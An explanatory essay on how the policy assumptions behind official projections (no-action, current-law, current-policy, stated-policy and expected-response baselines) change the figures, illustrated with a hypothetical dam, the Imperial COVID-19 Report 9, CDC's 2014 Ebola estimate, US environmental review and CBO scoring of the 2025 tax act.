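# No-action, current-policy and expected-response baselines in official projections, and which of them an AI risk warning should state

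## What a projection assumes about policy

Governments, central banks and international agencies publish projections of such things as the budget deficit over the next decade, oil demand in 2050 and the number of hospital beds an epidemic will fill. Each projection depends on an assumption about what lawmakers, companies and the public will do in the meantime. The publisher may assume that nobody does anything, that today's laws run exactly as written, that present practice continues, that announced plans take effect, or that people react as they usually do. A baseline is the projected course of events with which people compare a proposal, a warning or an outcome, and the assumption about policy can change it more than the choice of model does. Writers who warn of danger from artificial intelligence also have to choose an assumption about policy.

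### A weakening dam

A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on the policy assumption. A town lies below a reservoir, and water has begun to seep through the earth dam. Every year a contractor pumps grout, a cement mix, into the leaks. While this continues, the dam has a 1% chance of failing each year. Once the grouting stops, the chance rises by one percentage point a year, to 2% in the first year, 3% in the second, and so on. The contract has three years left. The council has also announced a concrete wall inside the dam but has not approved the funding. The wall would take four years to build and would cut the yearly chance of failure to 0.1%.

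Suppose a resident asks how likely a dam is to fail and cause a flood in the next ten years. To avoid a flood, the dam has to survive each year in turn, so if the yearly chances of failure are p₁ to p₁₀, the chance of a flood is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀). Different assumptions about what people will do change the yearly chances but not the formula.

| What people do | Yearly chance of failure | Flood within ten years |
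|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts, and the crew leaves today | 2%, rising to 11% | 49.2% |
| The contract runs out on schedule | 1% for three years, then 2% rising to 8% | 32.3% |
| The council renews the contract | 1% throughout | 9.6% |
| The council builds the wall, and the crew works until it is ready | 1% for four years, then 0.1% | 4.5% |
| The council reacts as an observer expects | a weighted mix of lapse, renewal and wall | 12.6% |

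The last row requires a judgement about what the council will do. Suppose an observer who knows its habits gives a 50% chance that it renews the contract and does nothing else, 30% that it builds the wall, and 20% that it lets the contract lapse. The chance of a flood is then 0.5 × 9.6 + 0.3 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 32.3, or 12.6%. All five rows use the same engineering, but the highest answer is about eleven times the lowest.

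### Projection, forecast and scenario

A projection calculates what follows from stated assumptions, whether or not they are likely to hold. The top four rows of the table are projections. A forecast states what its author expects to happen, with every assumption set at its expected value or weighted by its probability. Only the 12.6% is a forecast. A scenario is one internally consistent set of assumptions and its consequences, usually published beside others and without a probability. The engineers would be publishing scenarios if they printed the lapse, the renewal and the wall side by side and left the choice to the reader. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, makes similar distinctions. Under its *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast once somebody brands it "most likely".

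A projection can therefore be correct even if the outcome it describes never occurs. Suppose the engineers publish the 32.3%, the alarmed council renews the contract, and the dam is still standing ten years later. The engineers' figure was for a dam whose grouting stops after three years. The town never had such a dam, so the dam's survival neither counts against the figure nor proves it right. Survival does bear on the observer's 12.6%, because that figure already includes the council's response and would be wrong if the observer had misjudged the council. One surviving dam is weak evidence about a 12.6% chance, but a run of such forecasts could be checked against outcomes.

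Until the 1940s, population statisticians called their figures for future population "estimates". Birth rates rose unexpectedly in the middle of that decade, and the official figures proved badly wrong. Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, explains that demand for the numbers was too strong for the agencies to stop publishing them. They instead adopted the word "projection" for a calculation of what follows from a set of assumptions, with no claim about the actual future. Users still read the numbers as forecasts, sensibly reasoning that a census bureau was unlikely to choose assumptions it thought unreasonable.

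Two years earlier, Keyfitz (1982) had complained in *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?* that demographers called their projections conditional but stated the conditions vaguely or left them out, so nobody could redo the calculations. He reasonably decided to judge the projections as forecasts, since people used them that way. The 32.3% counts as a projection only if the engineers state next to it that it assumes the contract lapses.

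Stating a projection's policy assumptions may not stop people from mistaking it for a forecast. In 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA) published a scenario that counted only policies already in law, and warned that it was not a forecast. Sustainability by Numbers' *Will oil and gas consumption keep rising through 2050?* collects headlines that reported it as a forecast anyway.

### From no response to expected response

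A response is any change in law, company practice or private behaviour that alters the projected harm, even if it leaves the source of the danger unchanged. If families living below a dam move uphill, a flood is as likely as before, but fewer people drown.

A no-action baseline can mean that nobody responds to the danger, or that nobody does more than people have already done, and the writer has to say which. On the strict reading, even the grouting crew stops work, and the chance of a flood is 49.2%. On the looser reading, the council's signed contract counts as action already taken, and the chance drops to 32.3%. The looser reading can also include measures not yet adopted. In the baseline scenarios of IPCC (2014), "no further effort" means no effort beyond all the climate measures that governments have in force, have legislated or plan to adopt.

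American regulators use "no action" in a third sense. OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), the White House budget office's guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of federal rules, defined the no-action baseline as a reasonable forecast of the world without the rule under study. In that world, markets evolve, other agencies' rules take effect, and the harm the rule addresses may grow or shrink. OMB withdrew this version in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. But the idea predates the 2023 text. The US environmental regulator, EPA (2017), similarly defines its "no action" baseline as the best assessment of the world without the proposed rule.

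A current-law baseline is a projection in which enacted law operates as written, including its expiry dates. For the dam it gives 32.3%, the same as the looser no-action figure. The two can differ in other cases, because carrying out a law can require new decisions. The best-known current-law baseline comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which supplies budget figures to the US Congress, and it includes spending that Congress still has to vote on each year. *Separating "Current Law" from A "Do Nothing" Baseline*, by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a fiscal policy group, argues that CBO's projection is closer to a government that meets its existing commitments than to a legislature that passes nothing.

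A current-policy baseline is a projection in which present practice continues, including measures that are due to expire by law. The renewed contract, at 9.6%, is an example. This baseline is easily confused with the IEA's Current Policies Scenario (CPS), which the agency bases on measures firmly in place and cautious assumptions about new technology. According to the IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026), time-limited policies lapse in the CPS at the end of their term, so on this point it resembles a current-law baseline.

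A stated-policy baseline, such as the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario (STEPS), adds measures that a government has formally proposed but not yet adopted. In the dam example, it includes the wall and gives 4.5%. The weakness is that a measure gets no weight until it counts as a proposal and full weight afterwards, even if the council never funds it. The IEA faced this problem in 2026, when many governments had responded to the conflict in the Middle East only with speeches. It put those responses into a separate case.

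An expected-response forecast includes the responses that its author thinks likely, weighted by their probability and effect. That is the 12.6%.

These assumptions are ordered by how much policy response they include, from none to all that the author expects, not by severity. In the table, the forecast of 12.6% is worse than the figures for both the renewal and the wall, because the observer allows for the possibility that the council lets the contract lapse and those two figures leave it out. A response can also do harm. If drilling for the wall raised the yearly chance of failure to 5% in the third and fourth years, the stated-policy figure would be 12.1%, and the town would have been safer with plain grouting. A reader who knows only that one figure includes more policy than another therefore cannot tell which is higher.

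### The two jobs of a baseline

People want a baseline to be both a fixed reference for estimating the cost of a proposal and a description of what will probably happen. CBO offers its baseline to Congress as an outlook for the coming decade under current law and as a benchmark for enforcing budget rules. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *The Better Budget Process Initiative* argues that the baseline serves each purpose less well than it could because it tries to serve both.

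The dam example shows why. Suppose a year of grouting costs 1 million. The council votes for a three-year contract, recorded as costing 3 million, and when it ends, votes for seven more years. Under a current-law baseline, the renewal is recorded as costing 7 million, so the two votes account for the full 10 million. But suppose that after the first vote the treasurer had tried to make the baseline realistic by assuming that the council always renews. The baseline would already include the seven later years, so the renewal would be recorded as costing nothing, and the town would pay 10 million while recording only 3 million. Peter Orszag, then CBO's director, warned Congress about this problem in 2007 testimony quoted by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget. Scorekeepers can count the later cost of a temporary measure when lawmakers enact it or when they extend it, but if they count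 it at neither point, it never appears in the accounts.

So pricing requires a baseline in which the contract lapses. That baseline is of little use to a resident deciding whether to sell the house. If the council will probably renew the contract, 32.3% is far too high a figure for the resident to plan by.

The benefit of the grouting depends on the baseline as much as its cost does. Renewing the contract cuts the chance of a flood by about 23 percentage points measured from the lapse, but by only 3 points measured from the forecast, because the forecast already includes most of the effect of renewal. Both numbers are correct, so a campaigner for the contract could quote the first and a campaigner against it the second. OMB's rule for regulators is to compare costs with benefits only when both are measured from the same baseline.

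A baseline used to measure bills also has to be stable. If it included expected votes, a legislature's budget office would have to publish guesses about how members would vote and re-estimate the cost of every bill when those guesses changed. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Baseline 101* gives this kind of neutrality as one of two reasons for using current law. The other is that current law allows an accurate measure of what a new bill adds. The drawback is that the baseline projections are not predictions, as CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* states.

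Sometimes one baseline can serve both purposes. If the council had signed a permanent contract and planned nothing else, the law, present practice and the likely future would match. They differ when a measure is about to expire, or when a danger is alarming enough that somebody will probably act.

The regulators' baseline is both a standard for comparison and a forecast, because the analyst leaves out a single action and forecasts everything else. But an agency usually studies a rule because it intends to issue it, in which case the baseline describes a world that will probably not come about. OMB asked for more than one baseline in several situations, such as when an agency finalises a rule that is already in force on an interim basis.

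The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget wants CBO to publish two baselines. One, for enforcing budget rules, would assume that every provision ends on the date set in law. The other, meant as a realistic outlook, would assume that provisions continue unless lawmakers had marked them as temporary. The public could confuse the two numbers, but that seems less harmful than having one number that people use for both purposes anyway. Another approach is to change the label. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) now calls the central case of its annual energy outlook the "Counterfactual Baseline" instead of the "Reference case", and tells readers not to treat it as the most likely case.

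### Cut-off dates and expiring measures

The policy cut-off date is one of two details worth finding first in a projection. The projection leaves out laws and decisions made after that date. Modellers need a cut-off because the law keeps changing while they work. If the dam engineers set theirs at 1 March and the council renews the contract on 10 March, a report published in April will still give 32.3%. That figure will be correctly calculated but wrong for a resident who reads it in April, because it doesn't account for the renewal.

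A single publication can have several cut-off dates. CBO's February 2026 outlook used trade policy as of 20 November 2025, economic developments and the laws behind its economic forecast as of 3 December, and the laws behind its budget figures as of 14 January 2026. The outlook was published in mid-February, and by the 21st the Supreme Court had struck down many of the tariffs CBO had assumed, so the projection was out of date without any modelling error. Tully (2026), writing in *Fortune*, judged that an already gloomy picture had become much darker.

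The other detail is how forecasters treat measures that expire within the period. They can let them lapse, extend them, or give each outcome a probability. In the dam example, switching from letting the contract lapse to renewing it changes the answer more than four times as much as switching from renewing it to building the wall. The IEA publishes both treatments with the same cut-off of August 2026, letting time-limited policies end in the CPS and extending them in STEPS. EIA lets them end in its central case, and it acknowledges in its review of past outlooks that the design of its cases contributes to some of its over- and underestimates.

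The assumption about renewal matters more the further ahead the projection runs. Over three years the dam has a 3.0% chance of failing whether or not the council later renews the contract, because the current contract covers the whole period. Over five years the chance is 7.8% if the contract lapses and 4.9% if the council renews it. Over ten years those figures rise to 32.3% and 9.6%.

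## No-action baselines: what would happen if nobody responded

A projection labelled "no action" may leave out all policy, any policy beyond today's, or only a single proposal. It may also assume that private individuals keep behaving as before, whatever the government does, for example that families living below a dam don't move uphill.

An author can combine several of these assumptions, and the label alone does not tell the reader which ones apply.

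### Report 9: no policy and no change in behaviour

The best-known no-action projection of the COVID-19 pandemic appeared on 16 March 2020 in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), which Imperial College London published as its Report 9. The Imperial team simulated the epidemic in Great Britain and the United States by adapting a model built for planning against pandemic flu. In the model, people live in households, attend schools and workplaces, and infect one another there and in the wider community. The team assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others on average, a quantity called R0, and that 0.9% of infected people would die.

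With no response, 81% of the population in both Great Britain and the United States would catch the virus, and deaths would peak after about three months. About 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. These totals are roughly what you get if 0.9% of infected people die, since 0.9% of 81% is about 0.7% of the population.

Ferguson and colleagues projected this result for the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour", so their baseline excluded both government policy and changes in private behaviour. Earlier in the report, they called it highly likely that people would change their behaviour significantly even if governments ordered nothing.

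The scenario was unlikely, but it was not a worst case. The death totals left out the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would cause, even though demand for critical care beds peaked at more than 30 times the supply.

The team compared this run with two kinds of policy. Mitigation slows the epidemic without stopping it. Suppression brings the average number of people each case infects below one, so the epidemic shrinks. The best mitigation package isolated people with symptoms, quarantined their households and kept the over-70s away from others. Most of these measures lasted three months. In the two-year suppression runs, social distancing and school closures began whenever weekly intensive care admissions passed a threshold, and ended when they fell to a quarter of it. The table gives the results for Great Britain at an R0 of 2.4.

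| Response | Deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| None | 510,000 |
| Best mitigation package | about 250,000 |
| Suppression with case isolation, household quarantine and general social distancing | 85,000 to 98,000 |
| Suppression with case isolation, general social distancing and closed schools and universities | 12,000 to 53,000 |
| Suppression with all four measures | 8,700 to 39,000 |

The ranges reflect different thresholds for acting, with earlier action saving more lives. The response affected projected deaths far more than the infectiousness of the virus did. Raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 increased deaths without a response by about a third, from 410,000 to 550,000. Suppression cut deaths by a factor of 5 to 59 compared with no response.

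The low figures also depend on a demanding assumption, that governments and the public keep the measures up. In these runs, social distancing was in force for 68% to 89% of the two years. Ferguson and colleagues warned that if people abandoned the measures before a vaccine arrived, the virus could return in an epidemic about as large as the one with no response. They were not at all certain that suppression would succeed in the long term, because nobody had tried anything so disruptive for so long.

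### The 2014 Ebola estimate: nothing beyond today's measures

In September 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a no-action projection in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014) fitted a spreadsheet model to the cases that Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported by the end of August. They projected that the two countries would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 without additional interventions or changes in community behaviour, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. For the correction, they compared the number of hospital beds their model implied with experts' estimates of the beds in use, and estimated that there were about 2.5 times as many cases as reported.

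This projection assumed that existing measures would continue and no new ones would be added. The model sorts patients into those in a treatment unit, those at home or in the community with precautions such as safe burial, and those at home without effective isolation. The scenarios for Liberia start with 10% of patients in treatment units and 8% at home or in the community with precautions.

The effect of these shares is simple to work out. According to CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015), a patient infects 0.02 people a day in a treatment unit, 0.03 in a safer home setting and 0.3 without isolation. The model treats patients as infectious for six days, so they infect 0.12, 0.18 and 1.8 people respectively. The average with Liberia's starting shares is

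0.10 × 0.12 + 0.08 × 0.18 + 0.82 × 1.8 ≈ 1.5,

and the epidemic grows. If nobody had been isolated, the average would have been 1.8 and the growth faster still. A projection with no policy at all would therefore have given an even higher figure than the one CDC published.

Meltzer and colleagues paired the estimate with a scenario in which 25% of patients were in treatment units and 45% in safer home or community settings by late December. The same calculation gives an average of about 0.65, so the epidemic shrinks roughly as fast as it had grown. In the model, it was almost over by 20 January. In further runs that varied the start date, new cases peaked at 1,335 a day if treatment units began expanding on 23 September. Starting a month later raised the peak to 4,178, and starting two months later led to 10,184 new cases a day by 20 January, the last date in the model. The team did not examine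 whether anyone could supply the beds and staff in time.

By 27 December 2014 Liberia had reported 8,012 Ebola cases, compared with about 226,000 in CDC's original projection. Sierra Leone had reported 9,409, compared with a projected 7,600. Without the correction for unreported cases, the projection for the two countries was about 233,600, or 13 times the 17,421 cases reported. CDC's figure of 1.4 million is 80 times the reported number, but that ratio overstates the error because the 1.4 million includes unreported cases and is for a date more than three weeks later. Totals for the whole epidemic are less suitable for comparison than the December counts, because they include later months and Guinea, which CDC had left out of the original estimate.

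The Sierra Leone figures are a reason not to treat a no-action baseline as a ceiling. People responded there, though later than in Liberia, and the reported case count still exceeded the projection. Better recording may explain part of this. CDC had by then lowered its correction factor for Sierra Leone from 2.5 to 2.0. Multiplying each count by the factor in use at the time gives a projection of 19,000 cases and an estimate of about 18,800 actual cases. By this estimate, the epidemic was only about 1% below its no-action path at the end of December, despite the response.

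### "No action" in environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them, and to compare each proposed decision with alternatives, including "no action". The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees these reviews, explained "no action" in guidance that agencies relied on for decades, *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981).

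The guidance gave "no action" two meanings. When an agency updates the plan for land it already manages, the term means continuing the present plan, so the baseline is current policy. The Council dismissed an alternative with no management at all as "a useless academic exercise". When an agency decides whether to permit a new project, "no action" means that the project does not go ahead, so the baseline leaves out that one proposal.

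The Council on Environmental Quality told agencies to count what other people would predictably do if the agency did not act as a consequence of "no action". For example, if an agency refused permission for a railway to a facility, a developer might build a road and send lorries instead, and the no-action alternative could then be more damaging than the railway.

The Council on Environmental Quality has since withdrawn the *Forty Questions* and keeps the text online only as a historical document. It also rescinded the regulations that the document explained, effective April 2025, and confirmed this in a final rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). Agencies now write their own procedures.

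But the no-action alternative is still law, because Congress wrote it into the Act itself in 2023. Scarlett (2025), writing as the Council's chairman in *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, told agencies that they must analyse any negative environmental impacts of not implementing the proposed action. That wording fits a new project more easily than a plan already in operation. The case for counting the lorries is weaker, because Scarlett reads a 2025 Supreme Court decision, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, as freeing agencies from any duty to study separate projects that a third party would have to start. An agency might now leave out the road, although it may include it if it thinks the analysis would help.

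### "No action" in cost-benefit analysis

The no-action baseline in the budget office's Circular A-4 also excludes a single proposal, but it includes much more than the epidemic projections do. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), a research group at George Washington University, compared the 2003 circular, which is now back in force, with the draft of its short-lived 2023 replacement. Both versions call for a forecast of the world without the proposed rule and encourage agencies to consider how far people will comply with existing rules.

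This kind of baseline includes nearly everything that the Imperial team set to zero. It is also harder to produce, because the analyst has to forecast everything else that would happen without the proposed rule. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, graded the baselines agencies used for 72 rules from 2008 to 2010. The average score was 2.4 out of 5. Fifteen rules received a one, the grade for asserting a baseline without evidence, and four received a zero because the baseline was unclear or missing.

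Report 9 happens to contain an example of how much this choice can matter. Suppose an official had to value one measure, the closure of schools and universities, and took three different baselines from the report's results at an R0 of 2.4:

- Against no response at all, closing them for three months cut deaths in Great Britain by 2%, or about 10,000.
- Against a world that already had the best mitigation package, adding the same closure made things worse. The package alone cut deaths by 49%, and with the closure it cut them by only about 30%, which is roughly 100,000 more deaths. Fewer people caught the virus while the measures lasted, so fewer were immune when the measures ended and the virus returned.
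- Against a world that was already using the other three suppression measures for two years, closing schools whenever cases rose cut deaths from 85,000 to 8,700, at the lowest threshold.

To estimate what closing schools would achieve in Britain, an official therefore had to predict what else the government would do, and the 510,000 figure didn't help with that.

### The case for assuming no response

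A no-action baseline shows how much is at stake in a decision to act. The Council on Environmental Quality called the no-action alternative a benchmark for comparing the size of other alternatives' effects. It asked agencies to analyze that alternative even when a court or Congress had ordered them to act and they could not lawfully choose it. The analysis was meant to inform the public, the President and Congress, which could change its own order.

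The same guidance rejected unmanaged land as a pointless comparison, probably because nobody had a use for the answer. People choosing between two forest plans aren't considering abandoning the forest, but a legislature needs to know what its order achieves. By that standard, the Imperial team's projection without any response was worth publishing in March 2020, because governments were still deciding how much to do.

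The no-action projection did not decide the team's advice, however. Ferguson and colleagues said that perhaps their most significant conclusion was that even the best mitigation would leave hospitals needing at least eight times their surge capacity, which comes from comparing one response with another. The report's summary omits the no-action figures of 510,000 and 2.2 million, and the abstract of CDC's Ebola paper omits both the 550,000 and the 1.4 million.

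Assuming no response also means that modellers don't have to predict what governments will do. Epidemiologists have evidence on how long a patient is infectious, but no special knowledge of whether a cabinet will close schools or a foreign government will pay for treatment units. If they built a guess about this into the central figure, readers could not tell how much it had changed the result. A low figure based on an unstated assumption of a strong response might even persuade ministers that they didn't need to respond. CDC wanted its Ebola estimate to prompt a response. In the *Questions and Answers* (2014) published with the estimate, the agency declined to guarantee the numbers' accuracy and described them as "a warning and a call to action".

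Estimating how much action would help still requires a guess about the response, because the no-action baseline has to be compared with a response that people could carry out. CDC found that isolating 70% of patients would end the Ebola epidemic. *Modeling the Impact of Interventions on an Epidemic of Ebola*, from the same year, found that better contact tracing and infection control could reduce cases substantially but would not be enough to halt the epidemic.

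The gap between 510,000 and 8,700 may also overstate the effect of government orders. It compares a country that cuts its contacts drastically with one that does not cut them at all. If many people would have stayed at home without an order, the orders account for only part of the difference. Because the baseline sets both policy and private caution to zero, separating their effects would require another run in which the government does nothing but the public reacts.

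### Would people carry on as normal?

Such projections assume that people carry on as normal while deaths mount. In the Imperial run, patients fill every critical care bed in Britain as early as the second week of April. The simulated population goes on commuting, attending school and visiting friends while demand for those beds climbs to 30 times the supply. That assumption is improbable, and it becomes less believable the further the projection runs and the worse its results get, because deaths on that scale lead people to change their behaviour.

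The Ebola estimate gives this objection some support. About two weeks past the end of its data, the model was within 9% of the reported cases in both countries. Meltzer and colleagues suggested that about three months might be a better limit for such projections, because people could spontaneously change their burial practices or their contact with the sick. The January figure was for a date nearly five months past the end of the data. In Liberia, weekly cases peaked in mid-September, shortly before CDC published the estimate, so the published warning cannot have started the decline there, though it may have helped bring cases down afterwards.

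CDC also knew that part of the assumption was out of date. The figures used August data and did not account for the American relief effort already in progress, as Infection Control Today's *CDC Develops New Modeling Tool* (2014) reported on the day of release.

The modellers reply that they never presented the no-action case as likely. The Imperial team called its assumption "unlikely" in the sentence that stated it. Meltzer and colleagues wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" once governments delivered the help they had promised. When the projected cases did not appear, CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) explained that the earlier estimates had looked at what could happen "if nothing were done". CDC added that health workers had since opened treatment units and handed out home care kits, and that the affected communities had changed their behaviour. The phrase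 "if nothing were done" was imprecise, because the estimate assumed that nobody would do anything more, when nearly a fifth of Liberia's patients were already in safer settings.

The reply defends the arithmetic well, since both teams stated their conditions, but it is less convincing about how people used the numbers. The teams' own wording did not always help. Ferguson and colleagues wrote "we predict" and "we would expect" about a run they thought unlikely. Modellers could also use the reply to defend a bad model as easily as a good one, because they can always say that people's response prevented a harm that did not happen. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the projection.

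Modellers can also give a range for the no-action baseline instead of a single line. When CDC updated its Ebola figures in January 2015, its baseline assumed no further change in interventions or behaviour, and it added lower and upper bounds. The lower bound assumed that 10% of unisolated patients moved into safer settings every 30 days, and the upper bound assumed that 10% of isolated patients moved the other way. CDC based the 10% on Lofa County in Liberia, where average daily cases had fallen by 20% in about a week, and halved that figure to be cautious. The baseline for Sierra Leone was 15,700 reported cases by 20 March 2015, with a range from 13,500 to 20,100. CDC did not need to predict any government's decisions to produce that range, and the projection covered less than three months.

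## Current law and current policy in budget projections

A budget office cannot make a projection that leaves out all policy, as an epidemic modeller can, because taxes and public spending are themselves policy. CBO's current-law baseline instead follows rules about which laws to apply as written and which to treat as if Congress had already renewed them.

### The rules in section 257

Most of these rules are in section 257 of the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, which OpenJurist's *2 USC 907* reproduces. Projections must generally assume that laws on taxes and direct spending operate as written. Direct spending, also called mandatory spending, needs no annual vote and includes Social Security pensions. Congress votes on discretionary spending each year. Section 257 also makes exceptions, some of which require CBO to assume the opposite of what the law provides.

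| Item | Under the law as written | What CBO must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax cuts with an end date | They expire | They expire |
| Most spending programmes above $50 million a year with an end date | They expire | They continue |
| Expiring fuel and air travel taxes that feed a trust fund | They expire | They continue at current rates |
| Spending that Congress votes on each year | It stops when the funding runs out | It continues and grows with inflation |
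| Social Security retirement pensions once the trust fund is empty (2033 in the January 2025 baseline) | They fall by about a quarter | They stay at the full scheduled amount |

After a hearing in November 2025, Representative Ben Cline asked CBO to list its departures from current law and estimate the budgetary effect of each. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) attributes to them $3.1 trillion of the deficit in the January 2025 baseline for 2026 to 2035, excluding interest. Assuming that programmes continue past their end dates added $1.8 trillion, including $1.1 trillion for food stamps. Assuming full payment from trust funds that would otherwise run short added $1.7 trillion, mostly for Social Security. Assuming that trust fund taxes are extended reduced the total by $0.4 trillion. The $3.1 trillion total equals about 7% of the GDP that CBO projects for 2036.

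The assumption about discretionary spending matters far more. CBO told Cline that without it, the projected ten-year deficit would be "tens of trillions of dollars smaller" and a worse guide to future borrowing.

Each exception makes the baseline more realistic in one way but less informative in another. Mark Hadley described these trade-offs to the House Budget Committee when he was CBO's deputy director. Congress often extends expiring programmes, so assuming that they continue makes the projected deficit more accurate. But it also makes an extension appear to cost nothing, because the baseline already includes the cost. A baseline with full Social Security benefits shows what it would take to keep pensions as they are, but hides the programme's own shortfall. CBO publishes the missing figures separately. For example, when a bill extends a spending programme that the baseline already continues,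 CBO typically gives the cost both with and without the assumption that the programme continues.

The trust fund rule also lets Congress use the same money twice, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB). Suppose Congress raises $100 billion in new revenue for a fund that is about to run out of money. The fund can then pay $100 billion in benefits that it could not otherwise have paid. But the baseline already includes those benefits, so scorekeepers count all of the revenue as deficit reduction, and Congress can use it to offset $100 billion of spending on something else.

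The inflation rule can also mislead. If Congress appropriates $50 billion for a one-time emergency, the baseline includes that $50 billion, adjusted for inflation, in every later year. Lawmakers can then claim savings by not appropriating the money again.

Some critics see a bias towards spending in these rules, because most spending programmes continue in the baseline and most tax cuts do not. CRFB concedes that they have a small point but argues that both treatments count the same total cost over time. Suppose Congress creates a four-year spending programme that costs $10 billion a year. Scorekeepers generally charge the first bill for ten years of spending, or $100 billion, so extending the programme later adds nothing. For a four-year tax cut of the same size, they charge the first bill $40 billion and a six-year extension another $60 billion, which also comes to $100 billion.

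When the executive branch has formally proposed a regulation but not finished it, CBO typically counts 50% of the estimated effect in its baseline, because the change may not happen. It counts a final rule in full and ignores an idea that nobody has formally proposed. For example, a rule that would save $10 billion enters the baseline as a saving of $5 billion when an agency proposes it, and as $10 billion when the agency makes it final.

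CBO doesn't weight its baseline by how likely Congress is to repeat its past behavior. Under a 2010 law, tax cuts and new spending that lawmakers don't pay for can trigger automatic spending cuts. Representative Andrew Clyde complained that Congress frequently prevents these cuts by resetting the tally of unpaid costs to zero. CBO's baseline does not assume that Congress will do so again.

A single CBO baseline thus follows the law as written for income tax cuts, assumes food stamps will continue as they do now, and assigns proposed regulations a rough probability of taking effect. The baseline is called "current law", but a reader who takes that name literally will be wrong by trillions of dollars.

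Following these rules, CBO (2026) projected in February that federal debt held by the public would rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036, well above the record of 106% from 1946. The annual deficit would grow from $1.9 trillion to $3.1 trillion over the same period. Projected deficits for 2026 to 2035 were $1.4 trillion higher in total than in CBO's January 2025 baseline. Among the policy changes behind that increase, the 2025 tax and spending act added $4.7 trillion to deficits and new immigration policies added $0.5 trillion, while higher tariffs reduced them by $3.0 trillion.

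### The 2025 tax act: one bill, two costs

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 extended income tax cuts from 2017 that were due to expire at the end of 2025. Section 257 has the baseline assume that income tax cuts expire on schedule, so CBO's January 2025 baseline included the higher taxes that would follow. Senator Lindsey Graham, the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, had CBO use a different baseline for the Senate. On 28 June, CBO (2025) published an estimate of the bill against that baseline, which included the chairman's "adjustments regarding current tax policy" and in effect assumed that the expiring tax cuts would continue. The next day CBO published a second estimate against its own January baseline.

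Senator Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the committee, asked about the finance title, the part of the bill with the tax cuts. CBO's director replied the same day in *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (Swagel 2025). He wrote that the finance title would add nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits from 2025 to 2034 against the January baseline, and noted in a footnote that it would reduce deficits by $0.3 trillion against the Senate's baseline.

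Simple subtraction produces both answers. Let D be the total deficit over the ten years if the law runs as written and the finance title does not pass. In trillions of dollars:

| | January 2025 baseline | Senate baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Deficits without the finance title | D | D + 3.8 |
| Deficits with the finance title | D + 3.5 | D + 3.5 |
| Recorded effect of the title | +3.5 | −0.3 |

The 3.8 is not in the letter, but it follows from the two results, since 3.5 + 0.3 = 3.8. It is roughly the cost of continuing the tax cuts. The Senate baseline already includes that cost, so a title that adds only 3.5 appears to save 0.3.

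The estimates of the final act show the same gap. House Budget Committee Democrats (2025) report that the finance title increases deficits by $3,568 billion relative to the January baseline and reduces them by $194 billion relative to the Senate's, a difference of about $3.8 trillion. Lawmakers had made the title about $100 billion more expensive since June, but the difference between the baselines had not changed.

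Suppose a family paid $10,000 in income tax in 2025 and would pay $11,500 in 2026 if the tax cuts expired. A bill that keeps its tax at $10,000 counts as a $1,500 tax cut under a current-law baseline and as no change under a current-policy baseline, though the family pays the same amount in both cases.

The choice of baseline mattered because of the Senate's rules. Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority. Their budget plan let the Finance Committee add at most $1.5 trillion to deficits over the ten years. The Byrd rule separately lets senators object to measures that increase deficits after the period the plan covers. Merkley asked about both limits. The finance title exceeded both when measured against CBO's January baseline and neither when measured against the Senate's baseline.

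One argument for the Senate's baseline is that someone whose tax rate is the same in 2026 as in 2025 has not received a tax cut, so it seems strange to say that keeping those rates costs trillions of dollars. According to CRFB's summary, critics of the official rules also argue that a baseline is unrealistic and misleading if it lets tax breaks lapse when lawmakers will probably extend them. The official baseline continues food stamps past their end date, so it is fair to ask why it does not treat tax rates the same way.

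Democrats replied that the government would still have to borrow the money. In the Senate Budget Committee's *New CBO Data Reveals Republicans’ Budget Plans Explode the Debt and Deficit*, Merkley and Senator Ron Wyden cited a CBO projection that the Republican plan would add $4.6 trillion to the national debt over ten years. Democrats on the House Budget Committee objected that the Senate's estimate relied on "internally inconsistent assumptions about expiring policies".

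The Senate's estimate treated end dates inconsistently. It assumed the 2017 tax cuts were permanent although they had an end date, but it counted the act's temporary new tax breaks only until they expire. American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill* reports CBO's estimate that making ten of the temporary provisions permanent would add another $858 billion to deficits. If a future Senate again starts from current policy, it can extend the new breaks and record no cost.

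CRFB raised the same objection that Orszag had raised in 2007. Congress had counted the cost of the 2017 cuts only up to their end date, so the cost of the later years would never be counted. CRFB's *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt* calls current law the more appropriate baseline. It puts the total cost of the Senate's June version of the bill at $3.94 trillion, including $690 billion in interest.

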